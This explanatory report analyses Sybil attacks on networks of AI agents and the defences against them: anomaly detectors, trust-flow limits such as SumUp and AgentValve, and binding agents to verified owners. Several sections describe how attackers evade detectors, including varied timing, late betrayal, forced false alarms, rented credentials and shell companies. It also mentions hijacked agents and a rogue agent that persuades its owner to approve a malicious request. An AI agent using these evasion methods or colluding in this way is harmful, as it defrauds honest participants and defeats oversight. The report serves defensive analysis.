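AEGIS detected each of the four attacks in all three trials. It reported once a second and typically took about half a second to detect an attack. In a separate controlled test, a system that analysed each agent on its own missed all four attacks. AEGIS detected all four, but only three with its comparison between agents switched off. On the real machine, however, the coordinated attack also broke a rule about which files an agent could use, so a check on a single agent could have caught that version.

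The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the attacker never adapted, for example by waiting until the time limit had passed before reading the data.

AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). Only eight of the actions came from a workflow with more than one agent, and for those eight alone the upper limit is about 31%.

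Unlike a system that monitors unknown agents, AEGIS also doesn't have to infer whether agents' cooperation is legitimate, because the operator can specify in advance which agents may share data.

### Coordination on an open network

The clearest example from an open network is Moltbook, where four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li (2026) analysed in *The Moltbook Illusion*. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four accounts with a script.

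A search for repeated text would have missed these accounts, because their comments were more varied than those of other accounts. The average similarity between comments from the same account was 0.157 for this group and 0.258 for the rest. Li acknowledges that this variety could also mean that the accounts had several operators. The accounts at first commented 12 seconds apart, later almost simultaneously, and then nearly stopped posting. A rule that looked for any gap under a minute would have kept working, unlike one that looked only for 12-second gaps.

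Other patterns on Moltbook are weaker evidence of a shared owner. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) divided time into ten-minute periods and found two agents that were both active in 61 of the 64 periods in which either was active, a Jaccard coefficient of 0.953. But many Moltbook agents became active on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so two agents with unrelated owners could match almost as closely if by chance they started at about the same time.

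*Agents in the Wild* also describes 2,411 identical posts under 136 agent names as the largest coordinated operation it found. The posts were commands to create units of a digital token. One person could have posted them all, but 136 strangers who each wanted the token would have posted the same command too.

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, used a broader rule that flags a post if at least five agents comment on it or upvote it within ten minutes. They found 5,479 such episodes in 30 days, averaging about nine agents each. When they excluded activity linked to accounts that helped run the platform, only 2,375 flagged posts remained in their comparison. The number of episodes ranged from 2,058 to 7,485 as they varied the number of agents and the time limit. A post could meet the rule simply by being popular, and Mukherjee and colleagues caution that coordination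 isn't necessarily malicious and that nobody has verified which episodes were attacks.

### Honest agents that act alike

Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes when they vote, and they may also prefer the same answers. In the main test of Fortytwo, 17 of the nodes ran on one model. If that model favours answers written in its own style, its honest copies will favour one another more often than chance would predict and look like a colluding ring. Agents with the same task can also look coordinated. If 30 companies tell their agents to check a list of stolen cars at nine each morning, all 30 will open the same file within minutes of each other.

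Tests of a detector should therefore include honest groups that resemble attackers. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) does this for monitors designed to detect secret cooperation among agents. Its honest groups include agents that coordinate legitimately in private, refuse an instruction to collude, or openly state a preference. Of the three detection methods, only AEGIS has results from a comparable case, a single workflow with two cooperating agents.

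An attacker might also trigger false alarms deliberately. Suppose an honest MolTrust agent has four endorsers, and an attacker has 20 fakes endorse both that agent and a throwaway one. The two agents now share 20 of 24 endorsers, so their coefficient is 0.83. For an agent with 24 endorsers, the formula then deducts 200 points, enough to reduce any score to zero. The attack would work only if the attacker could endorse the honest agent without its consent, or get its consent by hiring it for small jobs.

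### Attackers that vary their behaviour

Attackers varied their timing long before AI agents existed. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) compared services that sold fake likes, using test pages monitored for 15 days. Most delivered the likes in bursts, some within two hours. One, BoostLikes, spread them out steadily, much like a genuine Facebook advertising campaign, so a detector that looked for bursts would have missed it.

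Late betrayal also works for groups of fake identities. For example, twenty fakes could disagree with one another on 99 routine votes and then vote together on a large payment.

Defenders reply that forcing attackers to vary their behaviour makes an attack take more resources or have less effect. Suppose honest Fortytwo nodes would rank a fake's poor answers in the top half 20% of the time. A partner that always supported the fake would rank them there 80 percentage points more often than an honest node. If the partner supported the fake only 66% of the time to avoid the penalty, the difference would fall to 46 points.

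Attackers who make their fake identities look different from one another can also make mistakes, because they have to keep each one's false details consistent over time. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) examined bots that changed the device details they sent to a website to look like many different devices. Some requests reported different platforms even though they carried the same cookie and so should have come from one device.

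The extra expense may still be small compared with what an attacker can gain. Kroehl estimates that a campaign needing 1,000 checks of MolTrust scores would cost about $50 to $100, plus blockchain fees. That might deter a spammer, but not someone trying to divert a $50,000 payment. Language models can also write varied comments at almost no extra cost. Detection is therefore likely to work best against careless attackers and those with little to gain.

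### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a network has 10,000 agents and 100 of them are fake. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the honest agents. It flags 90 fakes, but also 99 of the 9,900 honest agents, so more than half of the flagged agents are honest. Even if it caught every fake, only 100 of the 199 flagged agents would be fake.

The result depends on how common fakes are and how often the detector is wrong:

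| Fakes among 10,000 agents | Share of fakes caught | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 100 | 90% | 7% | 90 | 693 | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The second row could describe attackers that have learned to vary their behaviour. The third row uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the 42 harmless actions in the AEGIS test.

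A detector that examines pairs of agents must be far more accurate than one that examines agents individually, because 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs. If it wrongly flagged 1% of those pairs, it would produce about 500,000 false alarms, and the average agent would appear in about 100 of them.

Repeating the test adds false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged a new random 1% of honest agents each week, it would flag about 41% of them at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same agents, such as those used by customers of one popular shopping assistant, because they all behave alike.

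The flags are still useful for deciding which agents to investigate. In the first row of the table, an investigator would have to check 189 agents instead of 10,000, and nearly half of the 189 would be fake. But the flags are too unreliable for automatic punishment. Fortytwo and MolTrust both reduce an agent's influence or score without a further check, and AEGIS can suspend or end an agent's job. A company can look up who owns its flagged agents before it acts, but an open network would first need a way for flagged agents to show that they have different owners.

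## Can losses be limited without finding the fakes?

A network that can't tell which of its flagged agents are honest can instead limit the combined influence of an attacker's identities according to how much honest participants trust them. Anyone could still create as many identities as they like, but an attacker with 10,000 agents could steal no more, or cast no more votes, than with one.

### Ratings that start from trusted peers

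EigenTrust, an early step in this direction, was designed for file-sharing networks in which some peers handed out corrupted files (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). Each peer rates another by the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, and a negative total counts as zero. The method then scales each peer's ratings to add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by giving enormous ratings.

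A peer's trust score depends on the ratings it receives, weighted by the scores of the peers that gave them. Since those scores depend on other scores in turn, the method starts with a guess and repeats the calculation

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ

until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulation with 1,000 peers. Here *c*ᵢⱼ is peer *i*'s rating of peer *j*, *t*ᵢ is the current score of *i*, and *p*ⱼ is the share of trust that *j* has from the start. Only a few trust roots have such a share, and the constant *a* determines how strongly the result depends on them.

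Suppose the only trust root, R, has had eight good dealings with A and two with M, and *a* is 0.2. A has dealt only with R and rates it well. M can do the same, or its owner can register a second agent, M′, and have the two rate only each other:

| Agent | Score if M rates R | Score if M and M′ rate each other |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| A | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| M | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| M′ | | 0.15 |

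The second agent doubles M's score. Together the pair hold 0.33, more than A, although R rated A four times as highly as M. More fakes would not raise that total. In each round the group receives about 0.066 from R and loses a fifth of what it holds, however many identities it has, so its total settles at 0.066/0.2, or 0.33. Without a trust root, the group would lose nothing and eventually hold all the trust in the network.

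The attacker can therefore multiply the trust it gets from honest peers by 1/*a*, which is five in this example. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), Tran, Min and colleagues call this a big win for the attacker because *a* is small in practice. They add that EigenTrust has no provable limit on the damage from an arbitrary attack. EigenTrust also ignores the value of each transaction, so M could have earned its two good ratings with trivial jobs.

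In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of the peers worked together against it. But this depends on the trust roots staying out of the attacker's group. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. Without a central server, several other peers calculate each peer's score, and the majority answer is used. This makes the scores vulnerable to Sybil attacks again, because someone who runs most of the peers will probably also do most of the calculating.

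### Friendships as a scarce resource

*SybilGuard* (2006), by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, uses a social network in which each link stands for real trust between two people. An attacker can link its own fakes to one another without limit, but can't use software to generate links to honest people. To get such a link, which the researchers call an attack edge, the attacker has to win over an honest person.

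SybilGuard assumes that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that a short random walk from friend to friend could end almost anywhere in it. Because attack edges are rare, a short walk from an honest member will seldom cross one. The probability is at most *gl*/*n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges, *l* the number of steps in the walk and *n* the number of honest members. With 1,000 attack edges, 20 steps and a million honest members, it is at most 2%.

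An existing member accepts a newcomer only if a route from the member and a route from the newcomer meet somewhere in the network. Every member forwards routes by a fixed rule, so routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge and stay together. Routes from all the fakes behind one attack edge therefore follow the same path after crossing it, and the fakes compete for the limited number of places on that path.

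In an experiment with a million honest members, SybilGuard let in nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge (a friendship between a fake and an honest member). Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced that to about 10 in *SybilLimit* (2008). An attacker would need about 500 of these friendships to outnumber the honest members under SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit.

SybilLimit gave the first evidence that real social networks are fast mixing. Data from Friendster, LiveJournal and DBLP, a database of computer science publications, showed that these networks mixed within 10 to 20 steps. But in *SoK*, a 2013 survey, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues found from earlier studies and their own experiments that honest users form loosely connected communities, not one well-mixed region. An honest community with few outside friends looks much like a cluster of fakes, so the method can exclude it.

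Social links can still help staff decide which accounts to investigate. At the social network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that *SybilRank* ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user reports. These figures don't measure how many fakes the tool missed.

The idea is harder to apply to AI agents, because they have customers and suppliers instead of friends. Yu and colleagues chose friendships over records of past transactions because they considered the trust behind friendships much stronger.

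### Why identities behind a cut change nothing

A transaction record can still limit losses if each link has a capacity, such as the amount of money one participant would risk on another. Suppose the insurer trusts the garages' agent with $100, and the garages' agent trusts M with $5. M's owner creates a thousand more agents and gives the links among them a capacity of $500 each:

```
insurer —$100→ garages —$5→ M —$500→ M1, M2, M3 ...
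```

Let the insurer and the garages form one group, and all of M's agents the other. The links from the first group to the second form a cut, and the cut's capacity is the sum of their capacities, which here is $5. Everything that flows from the insurer to M's agents has to cross the cut, so the flow can't exceed $5. More fakes, or larger links among them, would add capacity only within the second group and wouldn't raise this limit.

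Cheng and Friedman proved their impossibility result for scores that treat all participants alike. They also gave conditions under which path-based and flow-based scores are Sybil-proof when computed from one participant's viewpoint.

Such a score limits the loss from each identity but not the total loss. Each of the thousand fakes can have a score of $5, so an insurer that checks them one at a time and pays $5 to each will lose $5,000. To limit the total, the system has to reduce the remaining capacity each time a participant draws on it.

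### Using up capacity: votes and sales

SumUp, which Tran and colleagues designed, limits the number of fake votes without finding the fake accounts. A trusted participant collects the votes, and each vote needs a path of links with spare capacity between the voter and the collector. If every link can carry one vote, an attacker with three links to honest people gets at most three votes, whether it has 30 fake accounts or 30,000. But a collector with two links could then gather only two votes in total, and half of the YouTube users in the researchers' data had no more than two links.

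SumUp therefore gives extra capacity to links near the collector. The collector hands out tickets, starting with 100 and increasing the number if many votes arrive. Each participant keeps one ticket and passes the rest to people further away, until none are left. A link can carry one vote, plus one for each ticket that passed along it. Further out, where no tickets arrive, each attack edge still carries only one vote.

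Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on networks from YouTube and Flickr and on a synthetic one, with 100 attack edges added. It let through about one false vote per attack edge. When fewer than 1% of honest users voted, it collected more than 90% of their votes. The limit on false votes is only probable, because an attacker who happens to be next to the collector can gain a large share of the capacity. If the collector reports a false vote, SumUp penalises every link on the path the vote took, since the attacker could easily replace the fake identity that cast it.

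The researchers also applied SumUp to votes from Digg, a site that ranked news stories by popularity. SumUp flagged hundreds of suspicious stories that Digg had marked as popular. The researchers checked a sample by hand and concluded that at least half of the suspicious stories showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies a similar limit to online sales. It cites an eBay user who created 260 accounts, invented positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. In Bazaar, every successful sale creates a link between buyer and seller, with a capacity equal to the price. A new sale can go ahead only if the network of links can carry its price from the buyer to the seller. Bazaar puts that much capacity on hold until the buyer gives feedback, so a seller can't collect many payments before the first complaint arrives.

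This limits the damage an agent can do by earning trust and then cheating. If the garages' estimator had sold 200 honest estimates at $20 each, it could steal at most $4,000, and Bazaar would flag an attempt to divert $50,000.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from five categories of eBay's British site. It would have flagged £164,792 worth of sales that led to negative feedback, or 36% of all such sales. It would also have wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of honest sales, depending on the category. But the simulation included only people with at least five transactions, so it left out most of the newcomers whom Bazaar is most likely to block.

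A new user has no links, so they can't trade. Friends can provide links, but they risk their own if the newcomer cheats. Otherwise the newcomer can leave a deposit with the marketplace, which creates links of the same value and returns the money later if there has been no fraud.

### AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, adapt Bazaar to AI agents that pay one another on a blockchain, where no marketplace operator keeps the accounts. A smart contract keeps them instead:

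1. At the start, the contract gives a few trust roots links of limited capacity to selected agents.
2. A new seller pays a fee that it can't get back, and receives a link from a trust root with a capacity equal to the fee. A new buyer can make a first payment through a trust root without having any links.
3. Before each later payment, the buyer gets a route to the seller from a pathfinder, a program that anyone can run. The route can combine several paths, each with a limited number of links.
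4. The contract checks that every link on the route has enough free capacity. It then sends the money to the seller and reserves the same amount of capacity.
5. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth the price of the purchase. If the buyer is neutral or misses the deadline, it only frees the capacity. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good.

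The seller gets the money before the buyer knows whether the service was any good. A complaint doesn't recover that money, but it does stop the same capacity from supporting another fraud.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit with an attacker that has several fakes and two incoming links from honest agents, each with a capacity of 10. The cut is therefore 20, even if the links among the fakes have a capacity of 1,000. The table follows some invented payments to three of the fakes, B1, B2 and B3:

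| Event | First link | Second link | New link | Total capacity of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 10 free | 10 free | none | 20 |
| a buyer pays 8 to B1 | 2 free, 8 reserved | 10 free | none | 20 |
| another buyer pays 10 to B2 | 2 free, 8 reserved | 10 reserved | none | 20 |
| a third buyer tries to pay 5 to B3 | no change | no change | none | 20 (payment refused) |
| the first buyer complains | 2 free | 10 reserved | none | 12 |
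| the second buyer is satisfied | 2 free | 10 free | 10 free | 22 |

At any moment, honest agents as a group could lose no more to the attacker than the free and reserved capacity of the cut. This limit includes payments still awaiting feedback, but not earlier losses. By the last row, the attacker has stolen 8 and could steal up to 22 more, because it gave the second buyer good service.

#### Hostile buyers

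An attacker can also harm the network as a buyer. It can pay through honest agents' links and then complain about good service, which destroys capacity along the whole route. To do this it needs a link into the honest part of the network. Apart from a first payment through a trust root, it can get one only by paying an honest seller and leaving good feedback. If a path can have at most *H* links, and at least one of them is the attacker's way in, no more than *H* − 1 links between honest agents remain for it to damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in total,

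honest capacity destroyed ≤ (*H* − 1) × money paid to honest agents.

If *H* is 6, an attacker that pays honest agents $100 can destroy at most $500 of capacity between them. A more exact count in the same paper lowers that limit to $400. The attacker's net cost may be much less than $100, since it receives the services it paid for and may get refunds.

An attacker can also tie up capacity without complaining, by making a payment, letting the feedback deadline pass and then paying again. Honest buyers can't use the reserved links in the meantime. Limiting the length and number of paths reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

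### Tests and costs

Zhang and colleagues placed between 1 and 10,000 fakes behind a fixed cut, and the amount at risk stayed the same. With two simpler methods, which counted positive reviews or added up reported sales, 10,000 fakes put 10,000 times as much at risk as one. The tests confirm that the software's behaviour matches the proof, but they don't show how much trust an attacker could earn in a real market, because they kept the cut fixed.

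A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at the Ethereum prices the researchers used, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. Direct links could often be enough, because 87% of the payments in the researchers' data went to someone the same owner had paid before. A payment that used eight separate paths of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36. Even $0.04 is too much for an agent that buys database lookups at $0.01 each.

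A bigger obstacle is that few agents have traded with one another. The researchers built a trust network from six months of Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents, optimistically assuming that every buyer had been satisfied. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and was split into 137 disconnected pieces. SybilLimit's assumption of a well-mixed network would fail completely here. Only 1.8% of possible buyer-seller pairs had any route between them.

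Even where a route existed between a pair, it often lacked the capacity for a payment. The researchers sampled 100 such pairs and tried payments of up to about $12. The whole network lacked the capacity for 44 of these payments. AgentValve could handle 50 when it allowed up to eight paths of ten links, and 13 when it allowed one path of two links.

A sparse network is also easy to damage. Removing the most important link cut off 12% of the pairs that had a route, and removing the top five cut off 30%, compared with less than 1% for five links chosen at random. In denser, artificial networks with six links per agent, nearly all payments could go through and targeted damage did far less harm. AgentValve would therefore work best in a mature market, though newcomers would still have to find a way to join the network.

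### What the limit leaves open

An honest newcomer must pay a nonrefundable $20 before it can sell a $20 service through AgentValve. Bazaar's deposit is fairer, but somebody has to hold the money and decide whether to return it.

Trust roots also control how much capacity newcomers can get, and whoever sets up the network chooses them. AgentValve's proof assumes the roots are honest. They are a kind of central authority, but their job is easier than that of the authority Douceur described, because they don't have to know which agents share an owner.

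A limit on what an attacker can steal at one moment doesn't limit what it can steal over a year. A seller whose estimates cost a few cents to produce can sell a hundred of them at $20 each, make a good profit, and add $2,000 to the amount it could later steal. Buyers may also fail to notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, and the seller can then steal the same amount again. If they notice only one fraud in four, a limit of $20 allows a total loss of about $80 on average.

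Hijacked agents also increase the amount at risk. If planted instructions take over an honest agent, the attacker can use the trust that others placed in it without having earned any of it. If an attacker hijacks 100 agents, each with $50 of incoming capacity from agents that remain honest, the cut grows by $5,000.

A limit on payments also doesn't help a group decide what is true. A company can absorb a loss of $20 out of $1,000, but the four garage chains need a yes-or-no answer about whether a supplier sells counterfeits. SumUp is more useful here because it limits an attacker's votes. If it holds the attacker to three votes and eight honest agents agree, the honest agents win a majority vote. But two collectors can get different counts, so the chains would first have to agree on whose count to use. SumUp also doesn't limit wrong votes from honest agents that the fakes have persuaded,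 or that make the same mistake because they run on the same model.

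## Should each agent be tied to a verified person or company?

SumUp and AgentValve limit an attacker's influence without finding out who owns which agent. Principal binding instead requires each agent's credential to name a verified owner, or provably link to one, so a service can count votes and ratings by owner. A bad record also follows the owner to new agents, which removes the benefit of whitewashing.

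Reid and colleagues recommend that, in open environments, each person get at most one root credential and every agent carry a visible link to the person behind it. Both measures are needed. A service can't tell that 40 agents share an owner unless the agents carry the link, and an owner with 40 credentials could link each agent to a different one.

### How 40 endorsements become one

Suppose the insurer is considering a parts supplier whose agent has endorsements from 40 other agents and complaints from three. If the insurer counts agents, 93% of the reviews are favourable. But the reviewers' credentials show that one company owns all 40 endorsers, while the complaints come from three other companies. If the insurer counts companies instead, only one opinion in four is favourable. If the endorsing company also owns the supplier's agent, the insurer should ignore its opinion too, which leaves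 only the three complaints.

An ordinary SVID would not reveal this, because it contains the agent's name but not its owner's. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose a "dual-identity credential", which contains the names and public keys of both. In the simplest version, an agent gets one as follows:

1. The agent creates a key pair and writes a request, which it signs to show that it holds the private key.
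2. The owner signs the same request and returns it.
3. The agent passes both signatures to a local helper program, which adds evidence about the agent's condition and forwards everything to an identity server.
4. The server checks the evidence and the signatures, then issues the credential.

Ni and Liu also describe two versions in which the request reaches the owner by another route:

| Who asks the owner to sign | Suited to | Main risk |
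|---|---|---|
| the agent | a developer with a hardware key on the same machine | a rogue agent persuades the owner to approve a malicious request, or an attacker steals the owner's key |
| the helper program | a company that checks every agent against central rules | an intruder in the owner's system can approve any agent |
| the identity server | an agent that a service provider runs for a client | an attacker intercepts the exchange and forges or replays an approval |

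Ni and Liu designed the credential for access control and accountability. In one of their examples, a campus network would treat an unknown agent as a guest, but could give it suitable access once the credential shows that it represents Alice from the research department.

Ni and Liu allow an owner to be a person, a hardware device or a program that approves requests automatically. The server must already have each owner's public key, but they don't specify how it gets the keys. Someone with 40 hardware keys could therefore enrol and be counted as 40 owners, unless whoever runs the server checks who holds the keys. The proposal was an individual draft, due to expire in September 2026, and its security section was still a placeholder.

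### Ways to verify an owner

A service can ask for several kinds of evidence, which differ in how easily one party can obtain more than one identity:

| Evidence | What it shows | How one party gets more identities | Does it name someone to hold responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| company records | a legal entity exists | register more companies | usually, though a listed director may be a stand-in |
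| state documents | a named person exists | borrow, buy or forge documents | yes |
| a fee or deposit | someone paid | pay again | no, but the service can keep the deposit |
| proof of personhood | a distinct person enrolled | rent or buy other people's credentials | not by itself |

Fees are the simplest to administer, but they protect only decisions with small stakes. Suppose a supplier would gain $1 million from a false verdict and needs nine fake agents to outvote eight honest ones. An entry fee would have to exceed about $111,000 per agent to make the attack unprofitable, and honest agents would have to pay it too. A refundable deposit of $1,000 costs an honest owner only $50 a year in lost interest, at a 5% rate, but it costs an attacker no more than that unless someone detects the misconduct and keeps the deposit.

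Proof of personhood relies on something that a person can't easily duplicate. At a "pseudonym party", people gather at a set time and each receives one token without giving a name. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so this resembles Douceur's simultaneous test, but it tests physical presence instead of computing power. The Idena network uses a similar test online, in which everyone solves picture puzzles within the same two minutes. This works only as long as AI can't solve the puzzles.

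Biometric systems compare each newcomer's face or iris with those of everyone already enrolled. They must be extremely accurate because the number of comparisons grows with the membership. If a face scanner mistook two strangers for the same person once in a billion comparisons, a system with 100 million members would wrongly reject nearly 10% of newcomers as duplicates.

### World's credentials for agents

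World, formerly Worldcoin, is a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. It verifies people with an iris-scanning device called the Orb. The scan produces a code, and World issues a credential called a World ID if nobody has registered that code before. In March 2026, the company announced AgentKit, a set of tools for connecting agents to verified people, in a post quoted by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that people can delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it.

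One person can delegate to several agents, and a website can still recognise that they belong to the same person. A World spokesperson said platforms could therefore let someone run several agents and set limits per person, according to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A ticket seller could cap purchases per person, and a software company could offer one free trial per person instead of one per account. Under the same rule, 40 endorsements from one person's agents would count as one.

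Unchained reports that a later expansion covers agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, but the user still needs a verified World ID. Relatively few people may have one. Axios reports in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, though in April it announced new and expanded integrations with companies including Zoom, Tinder and Shopify.

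Low uptake reduces security as well as convenience. Suppose a group of eight honest agents starts to require a World ID, but only two of their owners have one. An attacker then needs three credentials instead of nine to win a majority.

### What an owner's name gives away

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that services could use agents' credentials to link a person's activities. This is more dangerous than ordinary web tracking because an agent's requests can also reveal its owner's purpose. Visits to airline websites show little more than an interest in flying, but instructions to an agent booking a flight might show that its owner has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview they are hiding from their employer.

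A dual-identity credential makes such linking easy if the owner uses the same public key everywhere. The clinic, the airline and the recruitment site would all see the same key and could combine their records without knowing the owner's name.

Personhood credentials can avoid this. Each verified person holds a long random secret, and their software computes a different pseudonym for each service:

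pseudonym = hash(secret | service name).

The software also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the service that the pseudonym comes from a properly issued credential without revealing which one. If a person delegates this credential to 40 agents, all 40 show the same pseudonym at the recruitment site, so the site can count them as one person. The clinic receives an unrelated string. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers work on the same principle.

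This answers only part of the privacy objection. Two services can still match a customer by delivery address, payment card or the wording of requests. A large marketplace can also link everything a person's agents do there, which might include looking for housing and buying medical supplies.

Using a different pseudonym at each marketplace also weakens security, because a seller banned from one for fraud can join the next with a clean record. Letting the record follow the seller would bring back the linking that the pseudonyms were meant to prevent. A cheat could also escape a bad record by falsely reporting a credential lost, since a replacement with a new secret gives its holder new pseudonyms everywhere. But if the issuer refuses replacements, honest people who lose a phone may lose access permanently.

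A service that knows only a pseudonym also has nobody to sue. It could require a deposit, or an issuer could keep real names and disclose them under a court order. The second option makes people much more accountable, but their anonymity then depends on the issuer keeping its records safe.

### People without papers

Some people have no passport or company registration, live far from an iris scanner, or can't use one because of a disability. Principal binding could shut their agents out of services that they now use freely.

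One response is to accept several kinds of credential, so that someone without a passport can attend a pseudonym party instead. But a person who qualifies for three kinds can then appear as three people. An attacker who needs nine votes would need only three accomplices with three credentials each. The service could prevent this by checking for duplicates across issuers, but the issuers would have to share information about their users.

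It would be better to require a verified owner only where the number of separate owners matters, as in votes and ratings. Anyone's agent could read public information or make a small prepaid purchase. Unverified people would still have no say in the ratings, which could seriously disadvantage a small trader whose customers are mostly unverified too.

### Rented people and shell companies

An attacker can also pay real people for their credentials. If each person charges $50, the nine votes needed to defeat eight honest agents cost $450, a small sum for influence over a $50,000 payment.

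Delegation could make such deals easier. With tools like AgentKit, a person can authorise an agent without handing over a phone or appearing for another scan. A website may then be unable to tell whether the agent belongs to that person or to someone who paid for access. Stolen credentials cause the same confusion.

Several measures make renting or stealing a credential less worthwhile. If misconduct counts against the holder, people who rent out a credential risk losing their own access. A service can also ask the owner to confirm an important action directly, much as the identity server contacts the owner in the third version of Ni and Liu's scheme. But someone who has taken money for a credential will probably confirm whatever the buyer wants. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use one, although Reid and colleagues point out that frequent reissuing doesn't suit agents that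 run for long periods.

An attacker can set up shell companies without accomplices. If registration costs $200, nine companies cost $1,800, and each has a genuine entry in the company register. Checking for shared directors, addresses and ultimate owners will catch a careless attacker, but a more careful one can hire stand-in directors. Requiring companies to be at least a year old would slow the attack, but it would also exclude honest start-ups, and an attacker could buy older companies.

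Tying agents only to people doesn't prevent Sybil attacks by companies. A firm with 5,000 employees could have each of them authorise an agent, and all 5,000 would pass a test of personhood. The credential therefore needs to identify the party the agent acts for, here the firm. A record of which employee authorised the agent is useful for an audit but shouldn't give the firm another vote.

### Who checks the issuer?

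An issuer of personhood credentials can exclude someone from every service that requires them. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for 1,000 imaginary people, and if the credentials are anonymous, a service could not distinguish those people's agents from anyone else's.

Publishing the number of credentials issued in each area would expose the most obvious fraud, such as 30,000 credentials in a town of 10,000 adults, but not a few hundred extra credentials in a large city. Competition between issuers would make exclusion by any one of them less damaging, but people could again obtain several credentials.

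Reid and colleagues say that no issuer is trusted widely enough to take on this role for agents. They suggest that a standards body might organise one with government funding, but say that none has taken on the task.

### A responsible owner may not be an independent one

Tying an agent to a verified person or company, called principal binding, can establish that someone is responsible for the agent, which is valuable when it diverts a payment. A valid signature from the owner is good evidence of that link. A signature cannot show that two owners are independent, which is much harder to establish because it requires ruling out every possible connection between them.

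Suppose the four garage chains vote on the supplier again, with one vote per verified company. Two of the chains might have the same parent company, or a third might owe the supplier a large sum. All four credentials would be accurate, and each chain would be accountable for its agents, but the four votes still wouldn't be independent. Personhood credentials have the same limit, because they can show that 40 votes came from 40 people but can't rule out that one employer told all 40 how to vote.

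The group can ask members to declare shared ownership, loans and suppliers, and penalise false declarations, but only if it knows who the members are. An anonymous personhood credential hides the relationships the group would have to examine.

### What standards groups have settled

Flanagan reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at IETF 127, the standards body's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. There is broad support for giving an agent its own identifier, separate from its user's, and for building on existing standards. The draft that the WIMSE group adopted from Kasselman and colleagues also calls for records of which user an agent acted for.

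There is much less agreement on the details. In August, Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cited a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the group responsible for OAuth, the standard that lets people authorise one application to act for them in another. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals both called AAuth. At a June meeting, the OAuth group asked whether it could "collapse this to WIMSE identities and be done", according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

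In a joint session at IETF 127, the two groups discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy. In either case, a service that counts owners also needs a link from the identifier to the principal.

Flanagan argues that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a platform gives each agent a permanent identifier that reveals nothing about it, and other services agree once to trust the platform. A service could recognise a returning agent by its identifier, but could group agents by owner only if the platform supplied ownership information separately. The proposal covers agents that act on their own behalf, not those that act for a user.

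Others want more tracing. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group on shared audit records showing who initiated an agent's action and under what authority. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July, but AUDIT had one at IETF 127. The agenda included privacy and half an hour to discuss what the group should cover. Such records would help victims find the owner of a harmful agent, but anyone able to combine them across services could also track an honest person's activities, such as clinic visits and job interviews.
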